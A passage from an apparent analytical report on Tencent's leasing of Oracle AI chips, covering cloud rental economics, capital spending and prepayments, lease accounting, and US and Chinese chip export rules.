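Tencent could apply for approval, or try to remove personal details before a request leaves the country. But removing them reliably from contracts and spreadsheets is difficult, and an agent often needs the names to do its job. Customers might also object. Lau said that 60 of China's 100 largest companies use WorkBuddy. Many companies of that size are state-owned and seem very unlikely to send internal documents to an American company's data centres. Xiaowei would be even harder to move abroad, because it works inside people's private messages and payments. 虎嗅网 already lists privacy and permissions among the obstacles Xiaowei faces.

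Chips outside China are well suited to handling requests from users abroad, because those users' data never has to enter China. Tencent released WorkBuddy globally in late May, and Tencent Cloud (2026) presented it to customers across South-East Asia at a Singapore conference on 11 June. Tencent Cloud has since taken it to Indonesia. The Oracle lease apparently dates from the same half-year, so Tencent could well have had these users in mind.

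Tencent's users abroad do not yet need anywhere near 100,000 chips. 东方财富网 reports that a considerable share of usage already comes from abroad, but it gives no number and does not make clear whether it means usage of WorkBuddy or of the Hy models. If 10% of WorkBuddy's tokens came from abroad, the last row of the table implies that serving them would take 4,400 chips with Hy4 flash or 18,000 with Hy4. Users abroad would fill the Oracle lease only if they accounted for over half of WorkBuddy's tokens and every request went to Hy4.

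A five-year lease is a bet on later demand. Lau said that successful AI products often grow tenfold and that WorkBuddy is on that path. Serving ten times the foreign usage would take between 44,000 and 180,000 chips at November's efficiency. But Lau also expects inference efficiency to multiply every year. If it only doubled each year, the same chips could serve ten times the tokens after a little over three years.

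## Renting computing power to cloud customers

Tencent could also have used the Oracle chips to run other companies' work. It apparently paid Oracle in the second quarter of 2026. In its results for that quarter, Tencent gave growing demand from cloud customers as one reason for its large prepayments for computing power. It listed that reason last, after its Hy models, WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy and AI in WeChat.

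Tencent Cloud sells AI computing in two main ways. In GPU rental, a customer runs its own software on the chips and pays by time, even when they sit idle. In model-as-a-service, the customer sends text to a model that Tencent runs and usually pays by the token. Tencent can put many customers' requests on the same chips, but it bears the cost if too few requests arrive. It sells Hy4 as a model-as-a-service through TokenHub, according to IT168.

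Renting out chips and selling model-as-a-service differ most when models become cheaper to run. At 30% of its peak speed, an H100 running Hy4 flash could read about 45 million new tokens an hour. At Oracle's price of $1.60 per chip-hour, that would cost less than 4 cents per million tokens. Writing tokens, at 5% of peak speed, would cost about 22 cents per million. If better software doubled these speeds, a rental customer would get twice the work for the same rent. In model-as-a-service, Tencent's cost per token would halve, and Tencent would keep the saving until competitors forced its prices down.

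### Tencent Cloud and its rivals

Tencent does not publish its cloud revenue. Dolphin Research (2026), in *腾讯：利润罕见 “倒车”，AI 这笔学费要交到几时？*, puts it at 7% to 8% of Tencent's total, which would be about 15 to 17 billion yuan ($2.2 to $2.5 billion) for the third quarter of 2026. Alibaba reported 39.8 billion yuan for its cloud division in the third quarter of 2025, which includes sales to other parts of Alibaba. Tencent's cloud business is therefore probably less than half the size Alibaba's was a year earlier. In mid-2025, the research firm Omdia estimated that Alibaba had about a third of mainland China's spending on cloud infrastructure and Tencent about a tenth, with Huawei between them.

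Tencent does better in platform services, the databases and developer tools that run on rented machines. It ranked second in China by revenue from these services in the first quarter of 2026, according to the research firm IDC, as cited in Tencent's *2026 Second Quarter Results Presentation* (2026).

Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, led the model-as-a-service market. IDC estimated that it handled about half of the tokens that Chinese public clouds processed for customers in the first half of 2025. Alibaba had just over a quarter and the search company Baidu most of the rest, so Tencent's share was small. The whole market processed roughly 540 trillion tokens in those six months, and WorkBuddy alone now uses that many in less than a week. The two counts may not cover the same things, but market shares from 2025 are a poor guide to the market in late 2026.

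### The chip shortage

Tencent Cloud was short of chips in 2025. *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results* (Mo and Goh, 2025) reported that Tencent was putting its own needs ahead of renting computing power to customers. On the third-quarter results call, Lau said that Tencent had enough chips for internal use and that cloud revenue would be growing faster without the shortage (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). The shortage therefore fell mostly on cloud customers. Cloud revenue grew by between 10% and 20% that year.

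The remark alone proves little, because executives like to blame slow growth on supply. Cloud growth after supply improved is better evidence. In May 2026 Tencent told analysts that cloud growth would accelerate and that its spending would rise in the second half as more Chinese-designed chips became available, according to Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans): H2 investment to ramp up* (2026). Growth reached about 21% in the second quarter, when Tencent still described itself as "compute constrained". In the third quarter it gave more computing power to rental and model-as-a-service, and growth rose to 35%. Revenue from model-as-a-service more than tripled in three months.

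Reports differ on how fast GPU rental grew. 卫夕指北 says it rose by more than 30% from the previous quarter, while 智东西 says the increase was from a year earlier. The quarterly figure is more likely. If rental had grown by only a little over 30% in a year, it would have grown more slowly than the cloud business as a whole, and Tencent would probably not have named it as a reason for the acceleration.

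WorkBuddy, which Tencent also counts among the causes, explains only part of the jump. Dolphin Research estimates that cloud revenue rose about 4 billion yuan from a year earlier. WorkBuddy brought in at most about 0.8 billion of that, so at least 3 billion came from elsewhere. Some of the rest came from ordinary cloud services and some from higher prices, which The Next Web's *Tencent’s AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow* mentions. Still, the timing fits well with Lau's account that customers were waiting in 2025, since Tencent earned more once it had chips to rent to them.

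It is unclear whether renting out computing power earned Tencent much profit. Ma Huateng, Tencent's founder and chief executive, said that the cloud business's gross margin had improved, partly because of the extra computing power for rental and model-as-a-service (李, 2026, *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*). But the gross margin of the segment that contains the cloud business fell from 52% to 50% in three months. Dolphin Research suggests that the low-margin cloud business had become a larger part of the segment.

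The change in mix cannot be the whole explanation. The segment's revenue rose by about 3.4 billion yuan from the second quarter, but its gross profit rose by only about 0.1 billion. For mix alone to explain this, the extra revenue would have needed a gross margin of about 4%. Either the new cloud business made almost no gross profit, or margins fell elsewhere in the segment, such as in payments. Ma may also have been comparing the quarter with a year earlier.

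The chips that Tencent released were not necessarily foreign. 东方财富网's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026) reports that Tencent keeps adding Chinese chips, which can run the models it hosts. It also reports that Mitchell had seen no harm to the cloud business from the US restrictions. Model-as-a-service inside China is therefore a weak reason for the Oracle lease. GPU rental is a somewhat better one, because customers who train their own models often have software written for Nvidia chips.

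### Customers abroad

The lease makes more sense for customers outside China. Sun (2026) reports that the number of Tencent Cloud's overseas customers doubled in 2025, and Tencent partly credits expansion abroad for its faster cloud growth in 2026. It has also used WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy to move new customers' systems onto its cloud faster. Tencent Cloud already has data centres in Singapore, Jakarta and Bangkok, so chips in the region would be close to existing customers.

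There is also some foreign demand for Tencent's models. In August, Hy3 was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, an American service that sells developers access to many companies' models, and Hy4 flash later topped its daily ranking. But OpenRouter's users switch models easily, and a low price attracts them quickly.

Plain GPU rental would be harder to sell. Oracle rents chips directly to companies in South-East Asia, so a bank in Jakarta that wanted a thousand GPUs could rent them from Oracle. Tencent would have to undercut Oracle or bundle the chips with its models and other services.

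The lease was also large compared with Tencent's cloud business. At the $2.80 per chip-hour that Downing's comparison implies, renting out all 100,000 chips for a year would bring in about $2.5 billion. That is roughly a quarter of Tencent Cloud's annual revenue at home and abroad, if Dolphin Research's estimate is right. Overseas customers could plausibly have used part of the leased capacity, but they seem unlikely to use most of it in the first year or two.

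### Renting out chips as a fallback

The option to rent out computing power could affect Tencent's decision even without those customers in 2026. On the results call of 12 August, Lau told analysts that AI investment had "clear downside protection". Tencent made the same case on its slides, saying that most of the money was going into infrastructure that Tencent Cloud could rent out at attractive prices if Tencent did not need it. On the same call, management mentioned a resale profit of over 30% but added that Tencent did not intend to resell.

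Tencent executives varied in how strongly they described the expected returns. AsiaOne's *Tencent Q2 revenue climbs 11% on AI-driven ad gains* (2026) reports that Lau said renting out the computing power would be profitable by itself. Mitchell spoke of a "decent return", according to The Next Web. In the worst case, which Lau did not expect, Tencent would recover its costs.

Tencent's shares fell more than 5% the next morning, which Caixin's *Tencent Shares Fall as AI Spending Squeezes Profit* (2026) attributes to worry about the cost of AI. The Next Web objected that the fallback would turn Tencent into a "neocloud", a company that mainly rents out AI chips, which is a real business but very different from selling games. Merely recovering costs would also fall well short of Tencent's usual gross profit, which is more than half of its revenue. Dolphin Research wrote in November that investors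 would not trust calculations about the rental business until the profits appeared in Tencent's overall results.

Wallstreetcn's *Turning Point in the AI War?* (2026) reports that Bank of America kept its "buy" rating after meeting management, although the bank expected depreciation to reduce profits for a while.

On the August call, Mitchell replied that Tencent would earn more in the long run by building its own models than by renting out the chips. By November, Tencent had moved closer to the critics' position and was selling some of its new computing power to outside customers. 卫夕指北 thinks Tencent wanted to show investors some income quickly and had spare chips because inference had become more efficient.

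### How well the fallback would work

A 30% profit on a resale in August is weak evidence of what rents will be in 2030. If Tencent pays Oracle $1.60 per chip-hour for five years and sublets the chips, it could initially charge $2.08, 30% more than it pays, or the $2.80 market rate. The table gives the yearly fall in rents at which Tencent would break even, excluding interest and the cost of finding customers.

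| Share of hours sublet | Rent starts at $2.08 | Rent starts at $2.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% a year | 28% a year |
| 80% | 2% a year | 17% a year |
| 60% | loss from the start | 2% a year |

Rents have fallen this much before. An H100 often rented for more than $4 an hour in 2023 and for close to $2 in 2025, a drop of nearly 30% a year. Rents rose again in 2026, so even a four-year-old design can gain value when chips are scarce.

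Lau's own forecast weakens the argument. In November he said that equipment prices were high in 2026 and 2027 and would probably be much lower by 2028, 东方财富网 reports. If new chips become much cheaper, owners of old ones will have to cut their rents, and the Oracle lease would still have about three years left. If the rent stayed at $2.80 for two years and then halved, Tencent would make 22% over the whole lease with every chip sublet, but lose 2% with 80% of the hours sublet. If the rent started at $2.08 instead, it would lose 9% even with no idle time. Only recovering its costs would thus be a fairly bad outcome for Tencent, but not the worst case.

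Renting out the chips as a fallback would protect Tencent much better against the failure of its own AI products than against a slump in the industry. If WorkBuddy and the Hy models failed while ByteDance and others prospered, plenty of companies would want the chips. But if demand for AI fell everywhere, Tencent would be looking for customers at the same time as every other company with too many chips.

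The argument is stronger for servers that Tencent owns in China. Tencent can rent those out as it likes, and US export controls keep advanced chips scarce there, which supports the price it can charge. To rent out leased chips, it needs the owner's permission. Oracle's standard cloud agreement forbids customers to resell its services or make them available to others, but a customer spending $7 billion would normally negotiate its own terms. Neither company has published the contract. Oracle might have agreed more readily to let Tencent sell access to Hy models running on the chips than to let it sublet the chips, because the models are Tencent's own product.

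Tencent would also have needed customers whom US rules allowed. The obvious customers were Chinese AI developers, who wanted advanced chips and could not get enough of them at home. But the US rule of 16 November requires a licence for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power abroad. A South-East Asian company could still rent from Oracle directly, but Tencent would probably need a licence to rent Oracle's chips to that company. The same rule can therefore stop Tencent from both using the leased chips and renting them out, so it could remove this fallback when Tencent would want it.

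Dolphin Research asked how much of Tencent's prepaid money was tied to restricted chips overseas, but Tencent has not given a figure. Leaving some prepaid contracts may have protected Tencent through a refund rather than through rent from cloud customers. Neither Oracle nor Tencent has said whether Oracle returned the upfront payment.

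## What Tencent spends on computing power

Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan ($12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Capital expenditure covers computer equipment, software, data centres, land-use rights, offices and some intellectual property, so only part of it pays for AI chips. Rented computing power mostly appears elsewhere in the accounts. The figures in the table come from Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) and the company's later results.

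| Period | Capital expenditure, billion yuan | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 76.8 | 12% |
| 2025 | 79.2 | 11% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.9 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8 | 26% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 81.4 | 39% |

Tencent spent less in 2025 than it had planned. In March it forecast capital expenditure at a low-teens percentage of revenue, but in the third quarter it spent only 13 billion yuan, 24% less than a year before. Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* attributes the shortfall to the availability of AI chips, not a change in strategy. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports that Tencent was still deploying Nvidia's A100 and H100 overseas while chip supply limited its growth in mainland China. Tencent therefore had a reason to look for chips abroad, and it had the money to do so,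 with 495 billion yuan in cash and deposits at the end of the year.

Spending then quadrupled between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Third-quarter spending was far above the 55.4 billion yuan forecasters had expected, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Tencent's computing power probably grew more slowly than its spending, since Lau described equipment prices in 2026 and 2027 as high.

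For the rest of 2026, Tencent gave guidance on cash payments instead of total capital expenditure. It said these payments, which were 65.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, were already at their peak and should fluctuate around that level through the end of 2027 before starting to fall. At 65 billion yuan a quarter, Tencent would pay 260 billion yuan, or about $39 billion, in 2027.

### Capital expenditure, cash and prepayments

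News reports often confuse three of Tencent's third-quarter figures: 81.4 billion yuan in capital expenditure, 65.1 billion in cash payments for capital expenditure, and about 86 billion in prepayments for computing power.

Tencent records capital expenditure when it receives equipment, regardless of when it pays. iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* reports that Tencent typically has 60 days to pay its server suppliers, so cash payments lag behind capital expenditure when spending is rising. If deliveries were spread evenly over each quarter, Tencent's payments in the third quarter would have covered a third of that quarter's deliveries and two thirds of the second quarter's, or 62 billion yuan. That is close to the 65.1 billion it actually paid. The same method is less accurate for the last quarter of 2025, giving 15 billion when Tencent paid 22.4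 billion.

Tencent does not state the prepayments directly, but they follow from its free cash flow. 韦 (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*, gives the items. Operations brought in 2.6 billion yuan. Tencent then paid 65.1 billion for capital expenditure, 4.6 billion for media content and 2 billion for lease liabilities:

2.6 − 65.1 − 4.6 − 2.0 = −69.1 billion yuan

The prepayments came to 86 billion yuan, or almost $13 billion. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive, at 16.9 billion yuan. Tencent counts the prepayments in operating cash flow, which was 2.6 billion yuan and would have been 88.6 billion without them.

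The 86 billion and the 81.4 billion should not be added together, because the total can count the same equipment twice. If Tencent pays for a server in June and receives it in September, it records the payment as a prepayment in the second quarter and as capital expenditure in the third. Management recommended using the cash figure for this reason. Cash payments and prepayments can be added, and they totaled 151.1 billion yuan in the quarter, or 73% of revenue.

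Tencent's management expected cash capital expenditure to stay near its peak, while prepayments would fall because the company had already signed the long-term contracts it wanted. 第一财经's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026), a report on the November call, treats the two as the same thing.

It is unclear how much of the 86 billion was for rented chips. Management's warning about double counting implies that some of it paid for equipment Tencent would own, but management's remark that Tencent was leaving some prepaid contracts fits overseas leases better than purchases. 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026) lists much the same purposes as Tencent gave for the second quarter, from the Hy models to cloud customers. Tencent did not say how much went to each.

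*腾讯：利润罕见 “倒车”，AI 这笔学费要交到几时？* asks whether Tencent prepaid so much because it expected the US restrictions. The surge in prepayments is weak evidence that Tencent expected them. It could have wanted to secure chips while that was still legal, but a large deposit gives little protection against a rule that can stop the supplier from delivering. Suppliers can also demand more money in advance during a shortage.

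### Where the Oracle lease appears

At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the Oracle lease was worth about 47 billion yuan, of which about 14 billion was due upfront. The five-year lease would have cost less than Tencent's capital expenditure in the second quarter. The upfront payment was about a sixth of the prepayments Tencent made in the third quarter.

Tencent apparently paid in the second quarter, but this cannot be confirmed from its accounts, which do not list suppliers.

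A contract described as a lease may not count as one in the accounts. Under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases, the customer must control the use of an identified asset, which means getting substantially all the economic benefit from it and deciding how to use it. Numbered racks of servers reserved for Tencent could qualify. If Oracle could swap the servers whenever that suited it, and only had to supply a certain amount of computing power, the contract would be for a service.

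If Tencent accounted for the deal as a service, the 14 billion yuan would be a prepayment, which it would expense gradually as it used the chips. The remaining 33 billion would not appear as debt on its balance sheet. Tencent would record a cost of about 9.4 billion yuan a year, probably much of it under research and development, where Dolphin Research says rented computing power usually goes. Dolphin estimates that Tencent's research and development costs other than pay rose by nearly 5 billion yuan in the third quarter, to 15.4 billion.

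Under IFRS 16, Tencent would instead record a right-of-use asset for the chips and a liability for the remaining payments. Tencent's interest costs in 2025 were about 3.5% of its debt. At that rate, the remaining payments would be worth about 30 billion yuan at the start of the lease. With the upfront payment added, the asset would be 44 billion yuan. Tencent would then depreciate the asset by about 8.8 billion yuan a year and record interest on the liability. The total cost over five years would be the same 47 billion yuan, but slightly more of it would fall in the early years.

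If Tencent had recorded the Oracle lease as an asset, it would have been large compared with the 17.4 billion yuan of right-of-use assets the company held at the end of 2025. Quarterly depreciation on right-of-use assets would have risen by about 2.2 billion yuan, but the total was only 1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 billion in the second. So either Tencent treated the contract as a service, or Oracle had not handed over most of the chips by the end of September.

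Under either treatment, Tencent would not count the remaining payments as debt when it reports its net cash. It calculates net cash as cash and deposits minus borrowings and notes payable, which leaves out lease liabilities. The upfront payment reduces net cash, and a refund would increase it.

### The effect on cash and profit

Tencent's free cash flow was negative in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The company went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan at the end of June to net debt of 13.7 billion at the end of September. Negative free cash flow accounted for nearly all of that 71.9 billion yuan change. Tencent took in 8.4 billion more from selling investments than it spent on new ones, and spent about 6 billion buying back shares.

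The earlier fall in net cash was due more to payments to shareholders than to spending on AI. Net cash fell by about 49 billion yuan in six months, from 107.1 billion at the start of the year. Tencent had scheduled a dividend of about 41 billion for 1 June and, judging by Dolphin Research's figures, spent roughly 20 billion on buybacks in the first half. Without these payments, net cash would have risen despite the spending on AI.

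Tencent is now buying back fewer shares. It spent about 73 billion yuan on buybacks in 2025, and Dolphin Research expects it to spend less than HK$50 billion (43 billion yuan) in 2026.

None of this puts Tencent in financial danger. Its net debt equals about two weeks of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. At the end of 2025 it also held 673 billion yuan of shares in listed companies, although it could not sell them all quickly at that price.

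The effect on profit is smaller but growing. The new AI products reduced operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, from 83.3 billion to 68.1 billion, compared with a reduction of about 10 billion in the second quarter. These figures use Tencent's preferred measure of profit, which excludes items such as share-based pay. Dolphin Research puts the total reduction for the first nine months at 34.5 billion, against the 36 billion that Tencent had forecast for the whole year. Tencent will almost certainly exceed that forecast, since staying within it would require cutting the loss by about 90% in one quarter.

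The full effect of Tencent's 2026 capital spending has clearly not reached its profit yet, because a company spreads the price of a server over the years it expects to use it. Spreading the 166 billion yuan of capital expenditure from the first nine months evenly over five years would add about 8.3 billion yuan to costs each quarter. Quarterly depreciation of Tencent's property and equipment had risen by only 4.1 billion yuan since the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because buildings last longer than servers and some older equipment has dropped out of the figures.

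### Comparison with rivals

Tencent had been spending less than its main Chinese rivals. Alibaba said in November 2025 that it had spent about 120 billion yuan on capital expenditure over the previous four quarters, compared with Tencent's 96 billion. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance had spent about 150 billion that year and planned to spend 160 billion in 2026. Tencent spent more in nine months than ByteDance had planned for the whole year, though ByteDance may well have raised its plan since.

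The large American companies spend much more. Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was about $72 billion and Alphabet's about $91 billion, while Tencent's was $11 billion. At the start of 2026, Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year and Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and both later raised their forecasts. If Tencent spends 65 billion yuan in the fourth quarter, its total for 2026 will be about $34 billion, less than a third of the low end of Meta's initial forecast.

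Tencent's capital expenditure is lower than Meta's partly because Tencent is a smaller company. Meta's was about 36% of its revenue in 2025, and Tencent's was 39% in the third quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure also excludes most of Tencent's prepayments. Including them, Tencent paid $22.6 billion that quarter, a little under 25% of Meta's lowest forecast for the year. But Tencent expects prepayments to fall, so its spending that quarter was probably unusually high.

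### Leasing compared with buying

The table gives a rough estimate of the cost of owning 100,000 chips for five years. It assumes that each H100 costs $35,000 and each B200 costs $55,000, including the server and network. It also assumes that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts and each B200 needs 2, including cooling. The other assumptions are that electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data centre costs $11 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years, and annual maintenance costs 3% of the hardware price.

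| Cost over five years, billion dollars | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Five years' share of the data centre | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Maintenance | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total for an owner | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Oracle lease | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Tencent was paying nearly $2 billion more than an owner would if the chips were H100s, but less than the estimated cost of providing them if they were B200s. H100s are therefore somewhat more likely. However, Oracle could break even on B200s with a 15% discount on the hardware, which a customer of its size may well get, and the chips would still be worth something after five years.

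Leasing takes $2.1 billion upfront, while buying H100s and building the data centres would take about $5 billion. The lower initial outlay matters little to Tencent, which can borrow more cheaply than Oracle. Paying the $2.1 billion upfront instead of evenly over five years would cost Tencent only about $170 million at 3.5% interest, although new dollar debt would probably cost it more. Receiving the money early was worth about $380 million to Oracle at the top rate in its recent funding round. Both companies could gain from a large prepayment in return for a lower rent.

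Saving time is a better reason to lease. A new data centre usually takes a year or two to build, and longer if the local grid is short of power. Oracle already had sites in the region or was preparing them. US export rules also made it hard for Tencent to buy advanced chips for its own data centres, even outside China, but they still allowed the lease when it was signed.

In return, Tencent gave up any gain from a rise in the chips' value. In August, Mitchell said demand was so strong that Tencent could recover its capital expenditure almost immediately, according to ServerNews' *Tencent мгновенно озолотится, сдав в аренду свои GPU* (2026). Tencent can't sell leased chips to take advantage of such demand and can at best sublet them.

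Tencent also depended on Oracle to keep supplying the chips. If Oracle cancelled the lease, Tencent would have to find the same computing power elsewhere, even if Oracle refunded the whole upfront payment. At October's rate of about $2.80 per chip-hour, the 4.38 billion chip-hours in the lease would cost $5.3 billion more than Oracle had agreed to charge.

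## Why Tencent cannot simply buy advanced chips for use in China

Tencent could afford to buy 100,000 AI chips, but the US and Chinese governments decide which ones it can install in China. The United States bars Nvidia from selling its newest chips there. It licensed the sale of 150,000 older chips, mainly Nvidia's H200, to Tencent, but Beijing then held back the imports. Only about 10,000 H200s are known to have reached Tencent by the autumn of 2026.

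### How US export control reaches a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence and how to judge applications for one. BIS refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", but applicants have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review".

Nvidia designs its chips in America, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and many never enter the United States. BIS controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to foreign-made products whose production depends on certain American technology, software or equipment. The rule applies because TSMC cannot make advanced chips without American machines. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach when it rewrote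 other parts of its chip controls in November 2026.

BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion, for a TPP of about 2,400. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. The H100 is twice as fast with eight-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same. BIS excludes the extra speed gained by skipping zeros, which chip makers often include in their advertised figures.

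By this measure, 100,000 H100s equal about 670,000 H20s. The comparison is fair for training but understates the H20's usefulness for inference, which depends more on memory speed. The H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's.

### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

BIS introduced the controls in October 2022, citing the use of advanced chips in weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. Morrison Foerster describes the aim more broadly, as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, including civilian ones.

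The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met the first threshold, at 4,992, and exactly met the second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies could buy them for about a year.

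In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a measure of density, TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, so that companies could not buy more small chips instead. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just outside these limits. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9, and either a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 would have brought it under control.

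The 2023 rule also required sellers to have a licence to ship a controlled chip to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the chip was going. Tencent therefore could not get around the controls by buying H100s for its own data centre in Singapore. The A100s and H100s it was still deploying overseas in 2025 were presumably rented or bought earlier. But because the rule restricted shipments, using another company's chips over a network was generally still legal.

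### The H20's ban and return

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. This time it based the requirement on how fast the chip moved data to and from its memory and other chips, a speed that makes the H20 useful for inference. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

Washington reversed itself in July, and in August it began issuing licences after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips for all its customers.

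### The H200 decision

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the terms on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS moved chips to case-by-case review if their total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 40,000, nearly twice the limit.

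The seller has to certify that exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. It may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples before export. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips over a network, and the application has to list the remote users who are in China or have a Chinese parent company. That would be awkward for Tencent Cloud, because its rental customers change constantly.

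The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from other countries, according to the law firm Covington (2026). An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to go to the United States for testing before it can go to China, and the US government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chip arrives. The chips are probably routed this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

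BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in third countries. Tencent had a reasonable chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shenzhen, but almost no chance of one for its own H200s in Malaysia.

The government defended the sales on economic grounds. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump on American jobs and taxpayers, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, on strengthening the "American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them. Whether the sales are a good idea depends on how soon China could make enough comparable chips itself. If that will take many years, selling the H200 gives Chinese developers computing power they would otherwise lack. But refusing to sell mostly means Nvidia loses customers if China will soon have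 enough chips anyway.

### The licences for Tencent

BIS approved far more chips than Tencent received. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that sellers asked to export 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 of these were for Tencent and its subsidiaries, twice as many as for Alibaba and about 17% of the total. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover both Nvidia and AMD chips.

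Earlier reports gave lower figures. In May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* put the limit at 75,000 per customer, and in August the Financial Times put it at 100,000. Tencent's 150,000 is exactly twice the 75,000 limit, so the company may hold two licences, perhaps through different subsidiaries. The committee's figure comes from government records and is the best of the three.

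### The Pentagon's list

Tencent got these licences although the US Defense Department considers it a Chinese military company. The department added Tencent to its list of such companies in January 2025, and Tencent's shares fell about 7% in Hong Kong the next day. Tencent called the listing "clearly a mistake", said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier, and said the listing would not affect its business. Tencent is also on the 2026 edition of the list.

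The listing mainly restricts what the Pentagon can buy. Since 30 June 2026 the department has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers, with some exceptions. The listing does not stop American companies from selling chips to Tencent or American investors from owning its shares. BIS's separate Entity List covers companies that need special licences, and Tencent was not on it when BIS approved the chips.

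The political effect may be larger. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, released the records partly to show that BIS had approved chips for listed companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by Inquisitr, doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risks. Some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, but Tencent had been on it for almost a year before the first H200 approvals. An American supplier that does business with Tencent therefore risks criticism in Congress even when the business is legal.

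### Beijing's restrictions in 2025

Chinese officials began discouraging companies from buying Nvidia chips as soon as Nvidia could sell its H20 chip in China again. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden functions for tracking it or shutting it down remotely. Nvidia denied that it did. In August officials asked companies to justify ordering the H20 when Chinese chips were available. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported.

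In October, customs officers then began checking chip shipments at major ports more closely. According to the Financial Times, they first looked for the Nvidia products that Beijing was discouraging and later for smuggled chips as well. These checks helped enforce American export controls, although Beijing had its own reasons for them.

In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Tencent mostly pays for its own data centres, so the rule probably affected it less directly than the pressure on purchases did. But the rule closed off one group of Chinese customers to Nvidia and gave Chinese chip makers guaranteed demand.

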